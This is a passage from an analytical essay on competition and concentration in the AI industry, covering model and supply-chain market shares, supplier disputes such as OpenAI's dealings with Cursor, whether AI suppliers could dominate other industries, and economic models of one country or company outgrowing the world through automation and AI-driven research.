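Goldstein and Salib also point to prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its best model, o3, and four months later charged $1.25 for the better GPT-5. (They date o3 to January 2025, but it came out in April, so the price fell faster than they claim.) A monopolist whose costs were falling fast would also cut its price, though by less. Vipra and Korinek also raised the possibility that suppliers sell below cost to win customers and plan to charge more once rivals have gone. Since the leading companies are losing money, low prices alone don't show which explanation is right.

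The arrival of new companies is better evidence. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) agrees with Goldstein and Salib that AI is not heading for monopoly, but he takes the opposite view of costs. He thinks entry is so expensive that start-ups need partners with data centres and cash. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Competition regulators worried that such deals would let the cloud companies control the new market. Barnett replies that the deals divide the work sensibly, and that Microsoft got neither a vote on OpenAI's board nor lasting exclusivity. By late 2025 OpenAI could buy computing from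 other companies without first offering Microsoft the business, and it had signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

OpenAI's success probably helped it to renegotiate. A start-up with one cloud partner and few customers would have less bargaining power. Barnett counts 648 stakes that thirteen large technology companies took in AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025. These stakes brought in competitors, but they also left many of them dependent on the same few companies for money or computing.

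Barnett also thinks the same firms rarely dominate technology markets for long. Nokia's Symbian system ran 37% of the world's smartphones in early 2009 but 4% five years later, displaced by Android, which Google gave to other manufacturers for free. But Android and Apple's iOS have shared nearly the whole market since, so two dominant firms replaced one.

#### Low profits and great importance

Competition might limit an AI supplier's profits more than its power. In a scenario that Goldstein and Salib set in 2045, four suppliers have automated about 6% of the world economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition keeps their profit margins at about 1%, similar to a grocer's, so each makes $100 billion in profit, while world GDP is $672 trillion. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as immensely powerful.

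If one of the four suppliers threatened to cut off a hospital, the hospital could switch to another, and the supplier would lose a customer. If all four acted together, or a government ordered them to, the hospital would have no alternative. Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth might be more equal in this world because investors in AI suppliers would earn so little. That doesn't follow for capital owners in general. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power end up with almost all income even under perfect competition.

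### How competitive the market has been

Goldstein and Salib count three companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and perhaps a fourth, xAI. They say each of the four had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the two or three years before they wrote. None of them kept its lead, which is evidence against a strong first-mover advantage. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can enter, because the lead passed among the same few companies. A group this small is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023, although OpenAI's lead at the time proved less secure than it looked. A lead might become harder to overturn if AI systems came to do most AI research.

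Market shares vary greatly depending on what one counts. The table again uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which American competition agencies call any market that scores above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Measure | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the United States, December 2025 | ChatGPT, 75% | about 5,800 | 1.7 |
| Use of models through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
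| New frontier models in 2025, by developer | – | about 490 | 20 |
| New frontier models in 2025, by country | China, 48% | about 4,000 | 2.5 |

The chatbot shares Barnett reports come from StatCounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. This method overstates the share of chatbots that show many links, but that bias is unlikely to explain all of ChatGPT's lead, so one supplier was still far ahead among ordinary users.

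The other figures come from a paper on the AI supply chain by an economist at the State University of New York, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its customers can switch models very easily, and its data leaves out large businesses that buy directly from a supplier, so its figures probably understate concentration. They are most useful for showing what happens when switching is easy. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, which supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that followers can win customers from companies at the frontier.

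The count of new models weights minor and major releases equally, so the figure of 20 equal developers is weak evidence of who has customers. The split by country may matter more. American and Chinese organisations together released about 90% of the frontier models in 2025. An American or Chinese business that can choose among a dozen suppliers today could lose many of them at once if its government banned models from the other country.

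### The layers beneath the models

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration is much greater among the firms and countries that supply the AI companies:

| Layer | Largest supplier or suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | One of three companies, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
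| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

#### Chips and cloud

Nvidia sells about 86% of AI chips, according to Akimitsu. Google and Amazon now design their own, which gives some AI suppliers an alternative to Nvidia. This does much less to spread power further down the supply chain, because the Taiwanese company TSMC also manufactures Google's chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Akimitsu says Taiwan manufactures 92% of the most advanced processors. Goldstein and Salib agree that these markets look much more concentrated than the market for models, but don't predict how long that will last.

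Cloud computing scores below the agencies' threshold, yet Narechania and Sitaraman call it highly concentrated. Both judgements are based on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the index measures market shares, while Narechania and Sitaraman also consider how hard it is for customers to leave. A customer may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pay a fee to take its data out, and some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. By that standard, a cloud provider can have considerable power over its existing customers, even if new customers have plenty of choice.

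Cloud companies that also build models raise a harder problem, because combining the two layers can both lower prices and concentrate power. Suppose customers will buy 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P dollars, and the service costs nothing to run. One company sells computing to a second company, which sells the service, and neither has a competitor. The first company makes the most profit by charging $50 for the computing needed for each unit. The second then does best by charging customers $75, and sells 25 units. If the two merged, the most profitable price would be $50, and they would sell 50 units. Customers would pay less, total profit would rise from $1,875 to $2,500, and one company would control both layers. An antitrust authority that cares only about prices would have good reason to approve the merger. Narechania and Sitaraman would worry that the merged company could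 then refuse to sell computing to rival model developers. Barnett accepts that a company can sometimes shut out rivals this way, but sees little sign of it in AI, because developers can buy computing from several providers.

#### Minerals

The most concentrated inputs are often the cheapest. If gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a component, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.9% to that cost. But a manufacturer that can't get gallium can't make the component. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the supply, not paying more for it. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

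The index doesn't measure how important a mineral is to AI or how quickly others could replace the supplier. Gallium is used mostly in power electronics and optical parts, and much less in the processors themselves. It also isn't rare. Producers extract it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and other countries could do the same if they built the plants. Similarly, most cobalt is mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but China refines 79% of the world's supply. Akimitsu infers that the concentration results from decisions about where to build refineries, so governments could reverse it. Building refineries takes years, though, and a country that cut off supplies could do a lot of harm in the meantime, as the oil exporters did after 1973.

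#### Electricity

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for electricity, because the main obstacle is the wait for a grid connection. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to join the grid, up from under two years in 2008. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. The delay favours companies that already have electricity, so it could protect today's AI suppliers from newcomers even if training became cheap.

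It also gives other people some say over those suppliers. A data centre needs land, a grid connection and usually planning permission, which thousands of landowners, utilities and local councils can refuse. A company can often build in the next county instead, so one refusal has little effect unless many others refuse too.

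## Whether AI suppliers could take over other industries

AI suppliers need other industries for chips, minerals and electricity. Under full automation, those industries would also need the suppliers, because they would rent AI labour instead of hiring workers. The same AI could do the work of any industry, so its supplier could either sell its services to steelmakers and carmakers or compete with them.

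### Expertise that works in any industry

Firms that moved into unrelated businesses have often regretted it. ITT began as a telephone company and from 1960 bought about 350 companies, including Sheraton hotels, an insurer and the maker of Wonder Bread. It later sold many of them and in 1995 split the rest into three companies. Its knowledge of telephones was little help in other industries, and its head office could keep track of only so many businesses at once.

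AI could remove both obstacles. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as "synthetic labor" that its owner can copy almost instantly and use in many places at once. A supplier whose model had learned to run one bakery could use it to run ten thousand, and could use the same model to run hotels.

An AI supplier could enter each industry by starting firms or buying them. It could also leave the existing firms in place and charge them so much for AI that it kept most of the gain. Charging a high price is easier, since the supplier doesn't have to own firms in those industries.

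### Who keeps the savings

Suppose a logistics firm pays $60 million a year for staff, and AI that costs $6 million a year to run could do the same work. If only one supplier sells such AI, it can charge just under $60 million, because the firm's only alternative is to keep its staff. The supplier then takes almost all of the $54 million saving.

If several suppliers sell equally good AI, they can undercut each other to win the contract until the price is close to $6 million. The logistics firm keeps the saving at first, but if competitors have also automated, the firms will all cut their delivery prices to win business, and most of the $54 million will go to their customers.

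In an intermediate case, suppose the only alternative to the leading supplier is an open-weight model that makes more mistakes, and that running it and correcting its errors costs $16 million. The leading supplier can then charge up to $16 million.

| Who sells the AI | Highest price | Supplier's gain | Saving left for the firm and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $60 million | $54 million | $0 |
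| One supplier and a weaker open-weight model | $16 million | $10 million | $44 million |
| Several equal suppliers | $6 million | $0 | $54 million |

The example leaves out several things:

- Wages would change. If automation left many people looking for work, the firm might be able to hire staff for $40 million, and a single supplier could then charge no more than that.
- The firm could forget how to do the work. After ten years without staff, finding and training new ones might cost far more than $60 million, so the supplier could raise its price.
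- Switching costs money. A firm that has to redesign its warehouses for AI won't do it for a tiny saving, so the first contract would have to be cheaper.
- A supplier doesn't know exactly what AI is worth to each customer. If it has to charge everyone the same price, some customers will keep part of the saving.

The figures in the table are also a reason to doubt that suppliers would want to own other industries. A single supplier takes the whole saving without owning a logistics firm. With several equal suppliers, one that opened its own logistics firm would get AI for $6 million, but so would every other logistics firm. In the 1950s, economists at the University of Chicago similarly argued that a monopolist gains nothing by taking over its customers if it can already collect all the available profit through its price.

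The argument fails in some cases. When a supplier and its customer both have market power, a merger can raise their combined profit, as it did in the earlier example of a computing company and an AI service. If a government capped the price of AI, the supplier could keep more of the saving by running its own logistics firm. A supplier may also lose its technical lead by selling the product. Even where the argument holds, it is only partly reassuring, because a single supplier that every industry had to pay would be extremely powerful without owning any of them.

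### How a supplier could favour its own businesses

#### Keeping the best model

A supplier might keep its best model for itself because customers can use a model's answers to train a cheaper one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had the model about seven months before the public did. OpenAI spent much of that time on safety testing, but a supplier could use such a period to build products that no customer could match. However, a supplier that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it, and any rivals selling theirs would have more money to train the next ones.

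#### Learning from customers

A supplier can see which of its customers are growing fast, even if it never reads what they send. OpenAI has promised since March 2023 not to train its models on business customers' data without their consent, but it still knows how much each of them buys.

Amazon is a useful precedent because its access to data about independent sellers was evidently not enough for it to replace them. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used this data to develop Amazon's own products, and in 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use sellers' private data to compete with them. Yet Amazon's own brands have remained a small part of its sales, and independent sellers still supply about 60% of the items people buy there.

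#### Undercutting customers

An AI supplier can earn less by undercutting a customer than by selling to it. Suppose a supplier spends $5 a month per user to run its AI and charges a coding tool company $10. The company spends another $7 per user on everything else, so it must charge at least $17 to break even. If the supplier launches its own tool with the same $7 of other costs, its total cost is $12. To undercut the company's break-even price, the supplier must charge less than $17, so it earns less than the $5 per user it made by selling to the company.

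Undercutting can still be profitable if the supplier's product is better, if it plans to raise the price later, or if it fears that the customer will switch to another supplier. For example, a coding tool that offers several companies' models can steer its users from one model to another, a risk that a supplier avoids with its own tool.

Some companies that bought AI from a supplier have lost business when the supplier offered its own product to the public. Jasper, which sold marketing copy written with OpenAI's models, raised money at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write similar copy for free, and in 2023 Jasper cut staff and lowered its valuation. In April 2023 Chegg, a homework-help company, announced a tutoring service built on GPT-4. Two weeks later it admitted that it was losing new customers to ChatGPT, and its shares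 lost almost half their value in a day. But both companies sold text, which is what ChatGPT produces, so they were unusually easy to replace.

#### Buying customers and cutting off rivals

Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, has survived much more direct competition. It bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI while both sold competing coding tools. In June 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. An AI supplier agreed to pay that much for a tool it could have built itself, which suggests that Cursor had something its competitors found hard to copy, such as its users or its engineers.

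SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives mistrust as the reason. It states that Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

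IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI had a reason to distrust SpaceX and stood to gain from a weaker Cursor.

The threat was weaker than it sounded. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" but that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still have used those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

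OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's flagship model, Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections around how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

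OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants more revenue before it lists its shares and that SpaceX hopes to sell it computing power. If either guess is right, OpenAI gave way to protect its commercial interests.

Anthropic had done something similar with less warning. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with less than a week's notice. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through the following month.

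In both disputes the supplier acted because of who owned, or was about to own, the customer. A supplier that can do this has some influence over who buys other companies, since a firm is worth less to a buyer if the sale would cut off the firm's AI. The influence is small while other suppliers have good models. If there were only one supplier, it could decide which owners could stay in business.

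### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Companies elsewhere in the AI supply chain are also moving into neighbouring markets. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models, the kind that kept the price down to $16 million in the logistics example. The site has more than 18 million individual users and 200,000 company users, according to Nvidia. Fortune (2026) describes the purchase as one of the ways Nvidia is using its chip profits to secure positions beyond its core business.

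Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone and that users won't need Nvidia chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the outlet will be watching whether Nvidia still steers developers towards its own products. Nvidia has a good reason to keep open-weight models plentiful, because people need chips to run them. It has less reason to help models run well on chips from Google or AMD, and it could make its own chips the most convenient choice without breaking its promise. Developers can copy open-weight models to another site, so Hugging Face would lose some developers if it were badly run, but a rival site would need millions of users to be as useful.

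Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Officials have also looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. The report notes that such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing.

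In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Ganesh Sitaraman argues that a company that controls critical infrastructure can extend its power into the markets that depend on it, for example by favouring its own services over its competitors'. Cursor and Hugging Face fit this description, but both are in the software business, which AI companies already understood, so they are weak evidence that an AI supplier could take over shipping or mining.

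### What protects other industries

#### Land, mines and factories

Expertise is only part of what a business needs. Suppose the logistics firm's other costs, such as trucks, fuel and warehouses, are $140 million a year. If a supplier kept its best AI for its own logistics firm, that firm would spend $146 million in total, compared with $156 million for competitors using the open-weight model. A 6% cost advantage could let it undercut competitors in a business with thin margins, but only after the supplier had warehouses in the right places.

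An AI supplier could buy the warehouses, or the firms that own them. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about 2% of SpaceX's own market value of $2.64 trillion. But owners who expect automation to make their land or mines more valuable will ask for more. Using highly valued shares to buy an established company has also gone wrong before. In 2000 the internet company AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, a media company with much higher revenue, and the combined company reported a loss of almost $99 billion for 2002.

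Full automation would weaken this protection because robots could quickly build warehouses and factories, though they couldn't create more city-centre land or copper ore.

#### Licences and trust

Governments decide who may enter many industries. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, shows that an AI developer can succeed in transport, but it took eleven years to open a driverless taxi service to the general public in one city, Phoenix, and it still buys its cars from other companies.

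Existing firms can also persuade governments to keep newcomers out. Walmart, which had plenty of money and customers, applied to open a bank in 2005 but withdrew the application in 2007 after bankers, unions and members of Congress opposed it.

IBM was less successful in health care than Waymo has been in transport. It spent about $4 billion buying health data companies for its Watson AI system, but hospitals found the system's cancer advice unreliable, and IBM sold most of the business in 2022, reportedly for about $1 billion. Watson was far weaker than today's models, so its failure is weak evidence about whether doctors would trust a system that was clearly better than they are.

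#### The risk of losing customers

A supplier that competes with its customers gives them a reason to leave. Suppose a supplier earns $2 million a year from each of twenty logistics firms. If it opened its own logistics firm and all twenty switched to another supplier, it would lose $40 million a year. But customers don't always leave. Netflix has used Amazon's cloud for years, even though Amazon's video service competes with it. Walmart, by contrast, reportedly told some of its technology suppliers in 2017 not to use Amazon's cloud for Walmart's work.

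This protection depends on the number of suppliers, because customers of a single supplier have nowhere else to go.

AI suppliers also buy from one another, which makes some of them more careful about cutting each other off. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX has agreed to sell computing power to Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models, for $150 million a month, after similar agreements with Anthropic and Google. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, puts Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year and Anthropic would lose computing power it could not quickly replace. Reflection is more exposed, because either side can end its deal with 90 days' notice and its payments matter much less to SpaceX.

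### Acemoglu's warning and the case against it

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal asked seven experts what American capitalism would look like in 50 years. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, warned that a few firms would dominate more and more sectors. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, he also wrote that "there is nothing inevitable about growing concentration" and that AI could instead help people do new and more sophisticated tasks.

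Acemoglu's own forecasts suggest that any takeover would be slow. He expects AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term and to raise productivity by roughly 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). These estimates draw on studies of much weaker AI than today's, so they may well be too low. They are also consistent with his warning, which covers 50 years.

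The strongest argument against a takeover by AI suppliers is that a supplier would need a lasting lead over its rivals, a reason to enter other industries instead of just selling to them, and the land, licences and equipment to do so. Rivals have usually caught up with the leading supplier within months, so customers can switch. Selling AI is often as profitable as competing with its buyers. When everyone has equal access to AI, owning a good port or mine matters more, and existing companies already own those.

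The history of electricity supports this view. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that electricity's greatest benefits came from raising productivity in almost every other industry. Many American power companies owned streetcar lines until a 1935 federal law pushed them to sell, but they didn't take over the factories they powered.

The comparison with power companies has a serious weakness. A power company could not run a steelworks because it supplied only the electricity and lacked the knowledge of the steelmaker's staff. Under full automation the AI would have that knowledge, and the steelmaker would contribute only its site, equipment and permits. It would then be like a landlord, who can charge a good rent as long as the tenant can't find another building.

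## How one company or country could outgrow the rest

Owners of ports, mines and steelworks can bargain with an AI supplier as long as it needs them. If the supplier or its country grew fast enough to build its own ports and steelworks many times over, it could dominate other companies or countries without conquering them, because the owners would have much less to bargain with.

### The arithmetic of unequal growth

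If a country with 25% of world output, roughly the US share, grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years. It would start out producing a third as much as everyone else combined, and that ratio would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.262 each year. To produce 90% of world output, the country would have to produce nine times as much as everyone else. That is a 27-fold rise in the ratio, which takes ln 27 / ln 1.262 ≈ 14 years.

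| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 1% | 30% | 3% | 20 | 29 |

In the second row, technology spreads and lets the others grow by 20% a year, so the leader needs almost three times as long. The last row could describe a company that starts with a twenty-fifth of the country's output, though no company is that large yet. It needs only about twice as long as the country, because growth compounds.

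No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for long. China averaged about 10% for three decades after 1978, and that was exceptional. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that growth could be much faster if AI and dexterous robots replaced nearly all skilled labour, because factories could then build more factories without running short of workers. Suppose automated factories can double their number in two years if all of them build factories, but only 75% do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year.

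The condition about robots is demanding. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected AI to improve robots' dexterity quickly.

Growth rates could differ even if every country had the same technology. If one country reinvested 75% of its factories' capacity and the rest of the world reinvested 50%, their factory stocks would grow by about 32% and 22% a year. If the first country started with 25% of the world's factories, it would own 90% after about 43 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could gain power by sustaining higher savings than democracies.

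But growth this fast probably couldn't last for 40 years. In the second row of the table, world output would rise about 13,000-fold. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people use energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use kept pace with output, the economy would need more energy than all of that sunlight provides. A leader that pulls ahead slowly might hit physical limits before it reached 90%.

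### Growth that speeds up with size

In the table above, a bigger economy doesn't grow faster than a small one. Under full automation it might, because output could pay for more machine workers, and some of those would do research that made all the others more productive. Doubling the economy would then more than double what it could produce. Tom Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, models this with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output:

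Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. With k = 0.001, a country that produces 25 units grows by 2.5% a year at first, and one that produces 20 units grows by 2%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 38 | 500 | 83 | 6 |

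If both had grown by the same constant percentage, the ratio would have stayed at 1.25. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 40, which is impossible, so it can only apply until energy, land or something else runs short. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect even human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

Accelerating growth can also widen the gap in output between two countries even if the follower stays the same length of time behind. Suppose one country is always a year behind another on the same path. The leader's output today is what the follower's will be next year, so if output grows by 30% in that year, the leader is 30% ahead. If growth speeds up until output rises tenfold in a year, the leader is ten times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which output follows e^(t²). A leader one year ahead is then larger by a factor of e^((t+1)²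 − t²) = e^(2t+1), which is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one year and 150 after two.

When growth slows to 2% a year, however, a follower one year behind is only about 2% smaller. Davidson therefore thinks a leader that reached the limits of technology would lose its advantage as others caught up, unless it had already claimed resources they could not take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might secure rare minerals, file patents on a huge scale, or build solar farms on the high seas or in space. Space matters most in the long run, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of the resources in space, but a country with 90% could make its share permanent by claiming 90% of them.

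### What a country or company would need

#### More than half of the world economy

Davidson's equation applies to whole trading groups, because countries that trade freely can use one another's output to grow. Suppose a country with 25% of world output cut itself off, while the countries producing the other 75% kept trading with one another. With k = 0.001 again, the country's output would be 33 units after ten years and the others' would be 300, so its share would fall to 10%.

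To outgrow everyone else, a leader would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. He adds that the United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they could try to outgrow the rest as a group.

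#### A willingness to lose output

No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make its own advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept this because output that doubled every year, or even every week, would soon make up the loss. If output grew 30% a year, though, recovery would take about four years, and few elected governments would survive that. He considers a gradual separation more likely.

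#### Coordination

The leader would also have to stop its companies from selling its best technology abroad, even though the sales would make it richer. Davidson doubts that the United States would normally do this, because American firms compete for foreign customers and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks it could happen if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

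The members of such a group would have reason to distrust one another. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold a group of countries together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

#### The case of one company

Davidson thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, but more plausible than it sounds. The company would first need to be the only supplier of the most capable AI for months or years. In that time it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital took a year to double, as he first estimated for the early period, it would have only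 about $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that AI might be far more advanced by then and the doubling faster, which made the scenario seem more plausible to him. Governments would also have to leave the company alone while it built an industrial base that could be used to make weapons.

### When AI improves AI

A leader could outgrow the rest more easily if its AI sped up its own development. AI systems already help write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors. If each generation sped up research enough, each improvement would come faster than the last, and a lead of a few months could become very large.

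Such a loop doesn't always take off. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the first successful office photocopier must have helped Xerox's researchers design the next one, but photocopiers didn't improve explosively. Progress sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance. Based on past data on other kinds of software, they estimate a roughly even chance that this will happen once AI can do the research.

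Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the loop is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests of AI models. In rough terms, the loop works like this:

- Researchers improve their methods so that the same computing power achieves 1% more in training.
- On past data, a 1% gain of this kind raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
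- Suppose each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive. The better model then raises research effort by 0.065 × 15% ≈ 1%.
- Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort should bring about 1% more efficiency, and the loop starts again.

The loop just sustains itself if each point raises engineers' productivity by 15%, and below that each round adds less than the one before. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% would have required more than a ninefold gain.

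The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people judged their own productivity, and writing code faster doesn't speed up an experiment that is waiting for chips. In a 2026 survey of technical workers elsewhere, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, a twofold gain works out to only about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that it rises tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. Using that figure and keeping their other assumptions lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold is higher than 15%. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's researchers call their estimates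 "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point appears to be growing.

The AI companies' own figures suggest that AI is doing more of the research, but they don't measure how much AI is speeding up its own improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in 64% of cases, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and a share can grow 100-fold if it starts near zero. Anthropic's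 *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and build its successor on its own, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might do little for the leader's factories. AI could get much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and remain mediocre at running a port. It could also improve only part of its own training. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding AI agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste, making progress closer to linear than explosive.

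### Reasons to expect several powers

Beren Millidge leans towards expecting several powers, though he thinks nobody can be confident about it. His main argument is that a leader can pull away only if its AI doubles in capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a new model takes about three to six months, so a leader that is six months ahead can complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals begin theirs. If each round improved its AI by half, two rounds would put it 2.25 times ahead, a large lead but probably not enough to dominate everyone.

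Public evidence suggests that leads in AI are short, since followers have usually matched the best released models within months. But a company's unreleased models may be further ahead than its products. As AI takes over more of the research, the gap between companies' internal models will matter more, and outsiders can't see that gap.

Millidge also thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply their computing power for each equal improvement, and progress has been steady while funding and staff have grown exponentially. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues support his conclusion for 2025 and early 2026, but for a slightly different reason. They find that research still yields improvements at about a constant rate, but that more capable models speed up research only weakly, though this effect has been growing.

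Hardware is his third reason. An AI system can quickly think of a better chip, but someone still has to make it, and building power stations and data centres takes years. This looks right in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of the year, and they cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments. A leader with cleverer AI but no more chips than its rivals could run few extra experiments. But these limits would not keep the rivals equal, because a company that already had most of the chips would gain from a shortage. Davidson suggests that a leader might use its initial advantage to buy up most of the world's supply.

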